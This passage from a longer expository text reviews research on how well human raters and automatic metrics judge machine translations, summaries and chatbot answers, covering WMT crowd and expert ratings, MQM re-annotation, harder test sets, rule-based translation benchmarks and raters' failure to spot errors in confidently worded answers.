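These crowd workers could spot serious errors. When Facebook's system turned "detained" migrant children into "delayed" ones in Russian, they gave its translation 2.1 points on average, compared with 64.8 for the human translation. But averaging 15 ratings can't reveal a subtle error that most raters overlook.

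### Ten translations, four sets of ratings

The largest comparison came a year later. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated ten translations of each of two test sets from WMT's 2020 evaluation, covering 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English. For English–German, these were two ordinary human translations, a human paraphrase that departed as far as possible from the usual wording, and the output of seven machine systems. For Chinese–English, they were two human translations and the output of eight systems.

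They compared four sets of ratings, and in all four the raters worked through documents in order:

- WMT's original scores from 0 to 100. For Chinese–English, crowd workers compared the output with a human reference. For English–German, a mix of researchers and translators compared it with the source.
- Crowd workers' scores from 0 to 6, with one rating per segment.
- Professional translators' scores on the same 0–6 scale, with three ratings per segment.
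- MQM annotations from a separate group of professionals, also three per segment. They marked up to five errors in each segment.

The table shows where each group ranked the human translations among the ten. WMT's Chinese–English ratings cover only nine because the raters used translation A as the reference.

| Human translation | WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
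| English–German B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English–German A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English–German paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese–English A | – | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese–English B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation, by a large margin under MQM. For English–German, the human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points per segment, while the best machine system averaged 2.02. For Chinese–English, the two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine system averaged 5.03. WMT's raters had ranked one of those two human translations, B, below all eight machine systems.

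Freitag and colleagues describe the correlation between WMT's scores and MQM as low for English–German and negative for Chinese–English. The next table uses their published averages to count the pairs of translations that each group put in the same order as the MQM experts did.

| Ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
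| Professionals, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

WMT's crowd ratings of Chinese–English translations agreed with the experts' ratings no more often than expected by chance. Nearly half of the disagreement came from one translation, human translation B. The Pearson correlation between the crowd's scores and the experts' is −0.69 with that translation included and +0.28 without it. The crowd ranked the machine translations slightly better than chance but badly misjudged the human translator.

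The crowd ratings seem to have lost validity. Translation B scored 0.09 below the average machine system on roughly 1,700 ratings. WMT's standardised scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so if the ratings were independent, the standard error would be about 0.03. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and more ratings of the same kind would probably have confirmed the wrong order.

For English–German, crowd workers using the 0–6 scale agreed with the experts on 41 of 45 pairs, far more than WMT's researchers and translators did. WMT collected fewer than half as many ratings per segment and rated different documents for different systems, so some translations may have ranked low because their documents were hard.

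### Metrics that beat human raters

Freitag and colleagues also tested the automatic metrics submitted to WMT in 2020. Almost all of them agreed with the MQM experts more closely than WMT's own human ratings did. The table gives Kendall's τ with the MQM ranking for the machine systems alone and, for the metrics, also with human translations included.

| Scores | English–German | Chinese–English |
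|---|---|---|
| Average metric | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| WMT's human ratings | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Average metric, with human translations added | 0.12 | 0.16 |

BLEU and the other simple baselines did about as well as the average metric for English–German and somewhat worse for Chinese–English. These figures are imprecise because each language pair had only seven or eight systems. They also don't show that metrics generally beat crowds, since the 0–6 crowd ratings for English–German did better than the average metric.

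The last row shows that the metrics' agreement with the experts nearly disappeared when the team added human translations to the comparison. The metrics underrated human translators too, so they would have been little help in checking the parity claims.

### What went wrong with the ratings

The raters' skill, the missing context, a rating scale without error marking and the speed of the work could all have contributed to the failure of the crowd ratings. The experiments isolate the effects of some of these factors better than others.

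Skill made a large difference. Crowd workers and professionals used the same 0–6 scale, and both could see the documents. For English–German, the crowd's average scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31 and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The crowd got most of the ranking right, but it gave nearly everything about 5, so it would have needed many more ratings to be sure of the order. For Chinese–English, it also got much of the ranking wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one.

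The crowd also seems to have preferred literal translations. It ranked the English–German paraphrase below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues suggest that literal translations are easier to rate. A crowd worker can check a literal translation almost word by word, but has to understand both texts well to see that a freer one has the same meaning.

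The best evidence that context affects ratings is a 2018 experiment by Läubli and colleagues, in which the same professionals judged both sentences and articles. They preferred the human translation for adequacy 41% of the time when judging sentences and 52% of the time when judging articles. But missing context can't explain the crowd's errors in 2020, because those raters could see the rest of the document.

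Marking errors mattered less when the goal was to rank systems. Professionals who only gave a score from 0 to 6 ordered the translations almost exactly as the MQM experts did. On individual segments, however, Kendall's τ between the two methods was only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues conclude that professionals with a simple scale are enough for a campaign like WMT's, but that MQM is needed when systems are very close in quality. They also think that having to point to an error stops raters from marking down a translation merely for not being literal.

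None of these studies varied speed on its own. Microsoft's crowd workers had less than half a minute per sentence, but they also lacked context and probably training. The translation experiments therefore don't show whether professionals would do worse at that pace or whether crowd workers would do better with more time.

### Whether experts are right or merely different

Professional translators may have different tastes from most people who use machine translation, who aren't translators themselves. They might recognise and reward the habits of their own profession. Toral asks whether a machine should count as equal to a human if its ordinary users see no difference, even when an experienced translator does. The reasoning may also be circular. Läubli and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they assumed human translation was still better and wanted to know which evaluation methods would reveal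 it. Someone who doubts that assumption could say they only found the methods that favour humans.

The best reply is that experts can point to errors that other people can check. For a 2020 paper by Läubli and colleagues, one of the researchers, a native speaker of Chinese and English, looked for errors in translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced them. The human translation had at least one error in 81 sentences, and Microsoft's machine translation had at least one in 118. The machine translation had wrong words in 85 sentences and wrong word order in 17, compared with 51 and 1 for the human translation.

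Some of these errors are obvious once pointed out. The machine translated the name of a Hong Kong event as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. It also used "his family" for Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter. A rater who accepts the "Python" sentence on its own may have missed the error, which is hard to catch without the previous sentence, especially for someone who can't see the Chinese source.

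The experts didn't automatically favour human translations. The 2020 paper included a second human translation, which an agency had edited heavily to make it read well. This edited translation left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine translation, and professional raters did not find it significantly more adequate. The MQM experts also penalised the ordinary English–German human translations more than the machine translations for adding content that wasn't in the source.

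Taste still affects how much each error counts. Freitag and colleagues weighted a major error five times as heavily as a minor one because this gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. If only minor errors counted, Chinese–English translation B would rank last of the ten instead of second. It does better in the full ranking because it has fewer major errors, which the instructions define as ones that may confuse or mislead the reader. The human translations also rank highest in both language pairs when only accuracy errors count, so the result doesn't depend on the experts' sense of style. A reader who mainly wants pleasant prose could reasonably weight the errors differently, though the mistranslations would still be errors.

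### Why researchers could see the failure

The episode is evidence that particular groups of raters were unreliable under particular conditions. It doesn't show that people in general can no longer judge translations. In 2020, professionals who could see the full document still distinguished human translations from machine translations in both language pairs.

The original evaluations showed little sign of a problem. Microsoft's workers passed the planted checks, and all six rounds of ratings supported parity. Low agreement between raters was not a clear sign either, because the professionals' agreement was also low, with a kappa of 0.25. The decisive evidence came from outside researchers, who hired people who could find errors that the first raters had missed.

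Without the expert raters, researchers would have had only the WMT ratings and the metrics, which often disagreed. A metric could have scored lower because it ranked the machine systems the way experts would.

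## What professional raters miss and what helps them find it

Professional translators found errors that crowd workers had overlooked. But by 2024, WMT's raters were finding very little wrong with the best machine translations. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 points that year, and nearly every source text had at least one translation in that range. For English–Spanish, raters noticed hardly any errors in the top systems' translations.

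The texts may have been so easy that the translations were almost perfect, or raters may have overlooked errors. Either could produce a ceiling like this. Harder texts would address the first problem, but if raters were overlooking errors, WMT would mostly be giving them more to miss.

### Harder texts

To pick difficult texts from a large collection, WMT needed a way to recognise them before anyone had translated them. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* defines a text as harder for a system the lower raters score that system's translation of it. The program that predicted this difficulty best, Sentinel-src-24, starts from the same neural network as COMET-22 but takes only the source text as input and predicts the score a translation would get.

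The researchers tested several methods on WMT's 2024 data. For each system, they calculated Kendall's τ between a method's predictions and the human scores, then averaged the results over systems and languages.

| Method | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Rarity of the words | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.08 |
| Length of the text | 0.12 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.18 |
| The text's average human score (upper bound) | 0.22 |

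Even the upper bound is low, because a text that is hard for one system is often easy for another. The program came close to that bound, but GPT-4o predicted difficulty less well than a word count did. One of the sentences the program rated hardest was "City get a nice easy draw at home", which makes sense only to someone who knows that City is a football club. One of the easiest texts was the single word "Washington".

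As a side effect, the program strongly favours long texts. A test made up of texts that machines find hard may also make the human translation look better than it would on ordinary texts, because people and machines find different texts hard. On the 2024 data, the scores of four machine systems correlated with each other at 0.15 to 0.22, but with a human translator's scores at only 0.11 to 0.14.

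In 2025, WMT used a newer version of the program to choose news articles, video transcripts and social media threads, and people then removed any garbled ones. The organisers also replaced ordinary English news reports with opinion pieces. To save money, raters scored only the half of the test on which the systems' translations differed most.

Scores no longer clustered near the maximum. Kocmi and colleagues found that most passages still had at least one translation that scored 90 or more, but even the best system for a language often scored below 90. The spread varied by language. In English–Estonian, the average scores of the 19 translations that raters scored ranged from 32.4 to 83.1, while in English–Ukrainian the range was only 79.8 to 90.3.

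It is hard to say how much of this came from the program's choices. Literary texts got the highest scores, and WMT had too few of them to select by difficulty. In English–Estonian, the best score for literary text was 96.8, compared with 71.0 for video transcripts. But the transcripts contained mistakes from speech recognition software, which would have lowered the scores anyway. The organisers also suspect that marking errors is a poor way to judge literature, since a translation can be free of mistakes and still lose the author's voice.

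### Metrics that agree with raters better than other raters do

Harder texts don't show whether raters notice the errors in them. One way to check is to measure how well raters agree with each other, and whether a metric can do better. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 that people had rated more than once. For each test set, they treated one set of MQM ratings as correct and ranked the other sets of human ratings and the metrics by how closely they agreed with it. No rater contributed to more than one set of ratings, because people agree with themselves more than with others.

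The table shows a few of the results, with soft pairwise accuracy for systems and pairwise accuracy, counting ties, for passages.

| Test set | Evaluator | Systems | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | People using MQM | 96.5% | 58.9% |
| English–German, 2020 | BLEURT-20 | 85.5% | 51.7% |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | People using MQM | 95.2% | 52.9% |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | XCOMET-Ensemble | 91.2% | 54.6% |
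| English–Spanish, 2024 | People using ESA | 80.1% | 63.8% |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | CometKiwi-XXL | 86.1% | 67.2% |

In 2020, people using the same protocol agreed with each other more closely than any metric agreed with them. On the later test sets, several metrics did as well as or better than people, especially on single passages.

Metrics can beat people when human ratings are few, as Wei and Jia had found for whole systems, and each set here contained only one rating per translation. Suppose the true quality of translations has a variance of 1, a rater's error adds another 1, and a metric's error adds 0.5. If all the errors are independent, two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.50, while the metric's scores correlate with a rater's at 0.58. But the average of three raters' scores would do better than the metric, correlating with a fourth rater's at 0.61.

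Proietti and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that metrics have reached human level. The statistic for passages favours evaluators that give finely graded scores, as metrics do, over people who count errors or use round numbers. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. On the 2023 English–German data, most sets of human ratings did not do significantly better than BLEU, although that comparison used only 145 passages. Earlier studies had also shown that metrics often miss wrong numbers, wrong genders and words translated in the wrong sense.

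They also suspect that the texts were too easy. On one test set, a metric that measures only fluency, not whether the meaning is right, agreed with the MQM ratings about as well as the ESA raters did. They take this as a sign that the translations differed mainly in small matters of fluency. The same agreement would also occur if the translations differed in meaning but the MQM raters missed those differences.

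A metric can also score well by imitating particular raters. In one earlier project, developers got exceptionally high agreement by training a metric to match the individual raters whose scores served as the standard. Once metrics agree with raters as closely as raters agree with each other, a further gain may only mean that a metric reproduces the raters' habits. Proietti and colleagues recommend using harder texts, several ratings for each translation and better raters.

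### Raters who took eleven times as long

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested what better raters would find. They hired 13 professional translators who had degrees in linguistics or translation and had passed editing tests and interviews. The translators re-rated English–Russian translations of 497 segments from WMT's 2024 evaluation. Each segment had eight translations, one by a human and one from each of the seven best systems.

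The specialists worked without time pressure and used a new protocol called RATE. They sorted errors into about ten categories, graded each error from 1 (debatable) to 5 (critical), and gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A control group of native Russian speakers with advanced English rated the same texts using WMT's own ESA protocol. They didn't need a degree or any translation experience.

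| | WMT's raters | Control group | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment and system | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Distinct quality levels among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The last row counts groups of translations whose overall scores differed significantly. WMT's raters could separate only the weakest system from the other seven translations, while the specialists could separate almost all of them from one another.

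The control group found five times as many errors as WMT's raters with the same protocol, so most of the extra errors came from choosing different people and giving them more time. However, the control group also had extra examples of Russian errors in its instructions and saw all eight translations of a segment together, which may have made errors easier to spot.

The specialists' marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's marks covered only 21% of the specialists'. The 90% is too high, because Popov and colleagues counted a segment as fully covered whenever WMT's raters had marked nothing in it. If 60% of the segments were like that, for example, the specialists would have needed to find only 75% of the errors in the rest to reach 90%. The same rule can only have raised the WMT raters' score, so their true coverage was 21% or lower. Two automatic tools did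 better than WMT's raters, covering 33% and 44% of the specialists' errors.

Some of what the specialists marked may not have been errors. They and the control group both worked slowly, yet the control group's marks covered only 52% of the specialists' marks, and the specialists' covered 65% of the control group's. Within the control group, two people's marks overlapped by only 59%. Nobody checked the disputed marks independently. But the specialists classed only 0.33 errors per segment as debatable, and both slow groups found about eight times as many major errors as WMT's raters.

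The extra work changed the order of the translations very little. On overall scores, WMT's raters and the specialists agreed on the order of 25 of the 28 pairs, and all three disagreements were among the top four. In these data, therefore, the main problem with the quick ratings was that they were less able to separate translations of similar quality. Most of the team worked at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, but both groups placed that system fifth.

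The specialists' separate scores also help explain why the top of the ranking is unstable. They gave the human translation the highest score for fluency, 87.1, but put two machine systems above it for accuracy. If accuracy and fluency count equally, the human translation ties with the best system, Dubformer, at 83.9, so the winner depends on how much a reader cares about natural Russian. These results cover only one human translation in one language pair, so they can't show that machines are generally more accurate than people.

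### Consistent ratings that may still be wrong

WMT's raters spent more time per passage in 2025 than the 34 seconds of the year before, but the time varied widely by language pair, averaging 23 seconds for English–Ukrainian and more than 100 for English–Italian. WMT also stopped planting damaged translations to catch careless raters, because these checks were expensive and unreliable. Instead, all the raters for a language completed the same task so that the organisers could compare them.

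Agreement between raters on this task had little to do with how fast they worked or how many errors they marked. The correlation between raters was 0.64 for the fast English–Ukrainian ratings but 0.23 for English–Chinese, where raters took 96 seconds per passage. English–Egyptian Arabic had the highest correlation, 0.96, but near-zero scores for output in the wrong variety of Arabic probably inflated it.

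A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator checked English–Serbian more closely and found words that don't exist in Serbian but that raters hadn't marked, and correct passages that they had marked as errors. Some systems had used the Latin alphabet, which is common in Serbia, when WMT had asked for Cyrillic. Raters had marked whole passages as errors for this reason alone, but scored them anywhere from 10 to 90.

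The researcher then re-rated nine translations of 40 documents. Claude 4's score fell from 85.9 to 63.2, while the human translation's stayed at about 87. WMT's raters had marked 77% of the words in UvA-MT's translations as errors but gave it an average score of 81.7. The researcher marked 15% of its words and gave it 64.8. These are one person's judgements, and another careful reader might disagree with some of them. Still, they suggest that even a broad range of scores can contain large mistakes about individual systems.

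The researcher also marked passages where the translation was exceptionally natural, which ESA has no way to record. Under a protocol that only subtracts points for errors, these passages score no higher than merely correct ones. They made up 5.7% of the words in the output of GemTrans (a middle-ranked system), 4.2% in the human translation and 0.3% in Claude's.

### A second pass

The specialists in the Russian study may have had stricter standards than WMT's raters, so the extra errors they found don't show exactly how many the others had missed. A cleaner test is to have raters review their own work. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) did this with 18 professional translators who regularly used MQM, on English–German and Chinese–English news translations from 2023.

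In the second pass, a rater saw a translation with errors already marked and could delete, change or add marks. The marks came from the same rater, from another rater or from an automatic system, and raters weren't told which. The table gives the English–German results as percentages of the errors marked in the first pass.

| Who marked the errors first | Deleted | Changed | Kept as they were | Added |
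|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 10% | 6% | 83% | 41% |
| Another rater | 21% | 12% | 67% | 55% |
| An automatic system | 25% | 28% | 48% | 202% |

For every 100 errors they had marked, raters deleted about 10 on average and added 41 new ones, or 30 for Chinese–English. The raters were experienced professionals working to their own standards, so most of the additions are probably errors they missed the first time. Some raters may also have added marks because they felt a second pass should produce something.

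The second pass made raters more consistent with each other. Riley and colleagues compared ratings from separate groups of people, so copying couldn't have raised the agreement. For English–German, two single-pass ratings agreed 57.2% of the time on which of two translations was better or whether they were equal. Agreement rose to 65.9% when one rating came from a rater who had checked their own work and the other from a rater who had checked a colleague's. For Chinese–English, it rose from 52.6% to 56.6%. Higher agreement suggests better ratings, but it can't reveal errors that every rater missed in both passes.

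Riley and colleagues also tested whether raters would accept marks that were wrong. In one document per language pair, they marked random stretches of one or two words as major errors, only where none of the three original raters had found a problem. They mixed these false errors with the real marks of the rater who had found the most errors.

Raters should have deleted almost all of these marks. On average they left 12.8% untouched for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, but one English–German rater kept 78.8%. This rater was evidently willing to keep most marks that appeared to come from someone else, which makes the second pass risky when the first was poor.

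Even so, starting from an automatic system's marks improved the ratings. On almost every comparison, raters who did this agreed better with the twice-checked human ratings than raters who started from nothing. They also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. The automatic systems had found far fewer errors than people, so raters still had plenty to add. Raters might stop looking for errors if a system marked more text and its marks were convincing.

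### Several translations on one screen

Other translations of the same text can also give raters hints. If one version has "delayed" where another has "detained", a rater will probably check the source. Contrastive ESA, which WMT adopted in 2026, uses this approach.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on English–Japanese translations from 2025. Professional translators rated nine machine systems and a human translation, with one to four versions on the screen at a time. Each rater saw a given document in only one of these arrangements. Some translations appeared twice to measure how consistently raters scored them.

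| Versions on screen | Time per segment | Gap between two raters' scores | Errors marked per segment | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 points | 1.9 | 5th of 10 |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 points | 1.3 | 4th, tied |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 points | 1.5 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 points | 1.6 | 3rd |

Showing raters three translations of the same source together worked best. Compared with showing one, it cut rating time by 31%, partly because raters read the source once for several translations, and it reduced the average gap between two raters' scores by 3 points. The ranking was also slightly more stable when the team recalculated it from only part of the data.

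But raters marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations at once. They may have ignored trivial faults once they could see a worse translation, or they may have read each version less carefully. Either could also explain the higher agreement. The human translation rose from fifth place to third, which could mean that the comparison helped raters notice the machines' subtler errors, but only a few points separated these places. In WMT's official evaluation of the same language pair, the human translation had come first.

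Side-by-side ratings can be unfair if a translation looks worse next to a very good one. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. Position on the screen made very little difference. WMT can spread the neighbour effect evenly by choosing at random which translations appear together.

A separate, smaller test suggests that clear instructions also matter. It used the new protocol with one translation per screen, which still differed from ordinary ESA in its tutorial, its fuller guidelines and its scale, which has 5-point steps and an explanation of each range. Raters took 11% longer than with ordinary ESA but marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, and the gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The improved instructions therefore seem to have helped raters find more errors, while the side-by-side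 view made them faster.

### Written checks for each text

Unlike these methods, Zouhar and colleagues' Last Translation Benchmark, released in September 2026, tells raters what to look for. They argue that ordinary evaluation spends too much effort on easy texts and matters of taste. Their example from WMT's 2026 test is a short comment, apparently about a racehorse. Raters gave its four Czech translations 70, 90, 90 and 100 points, and a metric gave its highest score to the one raters had given 70.

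Contributors submitted texts that machines translate badly, each with a correct translation and one or more rules describing what a good translation must get right. The platform accepted an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations broke a rule and the contributor's own translation passed. A second contributor who knew both languages then checked that the example was fair and that the errors were serious enough for a reader to notice. The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

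One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, but holders of a men's record are presumably men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word. Under the rule for this example, the person or program checking the translation has to look for that mistake.

A language model that checked translations against the rules passed 99.8% of the human ones and 41.9% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 29 models tested. Without the rules, all six language models that Zouhar and colleagues tried as judges scored Gemini's translations higher on average than the human ones. A model that misses the clue about the nurses when translating is likely to miss it when judging too.

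A follow-up experiment tested how the rules affected people. Using contrastive ESA, 22 annotators who were fluent in both languages rated translations of 317 of the examples in 19 language pairs. They rated everything once without the rules and then again with the rules at the top of the screen, and they were free to disagree with a rule.

| Translation | Score without the rules | Score with the rules | Change |
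|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 | +9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 | −8.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 61.1 | 51.2 | −9.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 45.3 | −12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 52.9 | 39.5 | −13.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 | −11.7 |

The human translation's lead over Gemini grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. If the rules drew attention to real errors, fluent bilingual raters had missed most of the difference between a good translation and a flawed one, even when they saw several versions side by side. Mistakes like the one about the nurses support this reading, because a Czech speaker who has read the rule can confirm from the sentence itself that the translation is wrong.

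But the rules may also have led annotators to adopt the priorities of the people who wrote them. The same contributor wrote the rules and the human translation, so the translation was bound to do well on whatever that person considered important. An annotator may have noticed a lost pun in the first round and thought it minor, then taken off more points after reading that the pun was the whole purpose of the example. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and contributors disagreed about which problems mattered.

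The scores give some support to both readings. About half of the growth in the human translation's lead came from a rise in its own score, which overlooked errors in Gemini's output can't explain. Annotators may have realised that a strange choice was deliberate. For example, the Czech translator of the nurse sentence used a word closer to "health workers", which looks inexact until the reader sees the problem it solves. Or annotators may have trusted a translation because it appeared to follow the rules.

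Some of the fall in the machines' scores could have happened without the rules, since raters find many new errors when they go over their own work. A control group that rated everything twice without seeing the rules would show how much. Giving another group false rules, like the false errors in the re-annotation study, would test how readily raters defer to the rules they are shown.

The order of the seven translations supports the rules more clearly, because it was the same in both rounds. Annotators had ranked the human translation first and Google Translate last by their own standards, before they knew what the contributors cared about. For these translations, at least, the rules didn't change the order. They changed how far ahead the human translation was, which is where the contributors' priorities could have had the most influence.

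Contributors chose these texts because machines fail on them, so the numbers don't describe ordinary translation. The method also can't easily extend to any text, because somebody has to spot a problem before writing a rule about it. Language models could seldom work out for themselves what the errors would be. When they wrote their own rules before translating, the average share of translations that passed rose only from 7.3% to 13.0%. With the contributors' rules, the same models passed 89.8% of the time.

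## What human preferences reward in AI answers

Bilingual raters saw a much wider gap between good and flawed translations when given written rules about what to check. People who judge chatbot answers rarely get such rules. They usually make preference judgements, either by picking the better of two answers to the same question or by giving each answer a single score for overall quality.

In a preference judgement, the rater decides what "better" means. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told raters to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with the answer as a user. The instructions didn't cover how heavily to penalise a false statement compared with a clumsy layout, whether to look anything up, or how long to spend. MQM raters don't have to decide how to weigh errors, because a formula sets the penalty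 for each one.

People can therefore prefer the worse answer for two reasons. They may miss an error because they lack the knowledge or time to find it, or they may notice it but care more about something else, which the question allows. More skilled raters and more time help only with missed errors. If raters notice errors but discount them, researchers have to change the question.

A vote between two answers has no top score as a rating scale does, so a ceiling appears as a win rate that moves towards 50%. This happens because people call a tie or pick almost at random when both answers seem faultless. Lee found that ties were most common between models with small margins. Lee left ties out, which makes the margins look bigger. If 42 people prefer one model, 28 prefer the other and 30 call a tie, the first model wins 60% of the decisive votes, but only 57% if each tie counts as half a vote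 for each side.

### Four ways to judge the same summaries

The wording of the question can change which system wins. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers judge 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles in four ways. Three of these used a score from 1 to 5. Workers rated how much they liked the summary when they saw it alone, how well it covered the article's important points when they saw the article too, or how it compared with a human-written reference.

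For the fourth, Liu and colleagues split each reference into its smallest facts. A sentence like "The mayor resigned on Monday after a fraud inquiry" would give one fact about the resignation, one about the day and one about the inquiry. Workers then checked which facts appeared in each summary. Since a longer summary has room for more facts, a correction lowers the score of any summary whose length s exceeds the reference's length r:

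corrected score = (share of facts found) × e^((1 − s/r)/α)

Liu and colleagues set the constant α so that the corrected scores would no longer depend on length. The table shows how closely each kind of score followed the average length of a system's summaries. It also shows how well workers agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

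| What workers judged | Correlation with length | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Summary with the article | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Summary against the reference | −0.55 | 0.27 |
| Fact by fact (length-corrected) | −0.30 | 0.76 |

Giving workers the article seems to have changed their ranking of the systems very little. Across the 12 systems, scores from workers who had the article correlated at 0.93 with scores from workers who didn't (95% range about 0.75 to 0.98). The scores from workers who had the article had almost no correlation with the corrected fact scores (−0.09, 95% range about −0.63 to 0.51) and a weak negative one with the comparisons against the reference (−0.25). These figures are rough because there were only 12 systems.

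One explanation is that workers mostly went by their general taste in summaries. Liu and colleagues looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples both with and without seeing the article. A worker's score with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own score without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' average score with it.

Preferring longer summaries may still be reasonable. Before the correction, the published averages for the 12 systems give a correlation of 0.76 between length and the share of facts found. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and contained 44.5% of the listed facts, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and contained 36.4%, so someone who preferred GSum was getting more information. The correction almost erases this difference (34.9 to 34.1), so part of the disagreement between workers' preferences and the corrected fact scores follows from how Liu and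 colleagues defined the scores. The correction can't explain why preferences also disagreed with the direct comparisons against the reference, which weren't corrected in this way.

A separate set of ratings included GPT-3 and T0, two general-purpose language models that nobody had tuned specifically for this task.

| Source of the summary | Alone (1–5) | With the article (1–5) | Against the reference (1–5) | Facts found | Words |
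|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

Workers rated GPT-3's summaries highest when they had no reference summary and lowest when they had one. Length can't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, because their summaries were equally long. GPT-3's last place when compared with the reference's facts doesn't prove that its summaries were worse. BART and BRIO were trained on similar references, so they had an advantage in selecting the same facts, and readers often prefer a language model's summary to the reference.

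The experiment doesn't establish which ranking is right, but it does show that workers' preferences are poor evidence about whether a summary keeps the facts on a particular list. The preferences lack validity for that purpose, even though they separated the systems more reliably than the reference-based scores did. The main cause was the question workers were asked, since the same pool agreed closely when they only had to decide whether a single fact was present.

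The question workers are asked also determines which metrics look good. Kendall's τ between ROUGE-1 and human scores was 0.84 when workers compared summaries with the reference and −0.21 when they judged them against the article. For QAEval, a metric that asks questions about the text, τ was −0.08 with the reference and 0.52 with the article. Researchers with only one kind of human score would have rejected QAEval if workers had used the reference, or ROUGE-1 if they had used the article.

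### False statements in a confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters notice factual errors in chatbot answers. They used models from 2022 and 2023, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, and current ones make different mistakes. The experiment is still useful because it changed the tone of the answers on purpose.

In a first round, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another group score the same texts for overall quality. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, far more than false statements or misreadings of the request did.

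That result could mean that people don't care much about accuracy, or that they didn't see the errors. To find out, the team used hidden instructions to make models sound cautious and unsure, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked about 60 answers in each style themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

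| Style of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers and the researchers ranked the styles in opposite order, with the workers finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the researchers finding the most. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught at most about a tenth of the errors in assertive answers and a fifth of those in ordinary ones. With so few checked answers, the differences between the researchers' percentages could be due to chance, but the gap between the researchers and the workers on ordinary and assertive answers is too large for that.

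The crowd's judgements were therefore no longer a valid measure of factual accuracy. In the first round, false statements lowered quality scores only slightly, but this result is also hard to interpret because similar workers had to find the errors. If they missed most of them, we can't use the quality scores to determine how much people mind an error that they know about.

The usual checks didn't reveal the problem. Hosking and colleagues planted answers to the wrong question, and workers scored them below the answer shown beside them in over 97% of cases. Workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. That was the lowest figure for any kind of error, but the researchers still considered it good.

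Lack of time probably contributed. Workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers and look for seven kinds of error in each. They were also supposed to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, which would be difficult at that speed. But the researchers also had more expertise and knew what the experiment was about, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of ability.

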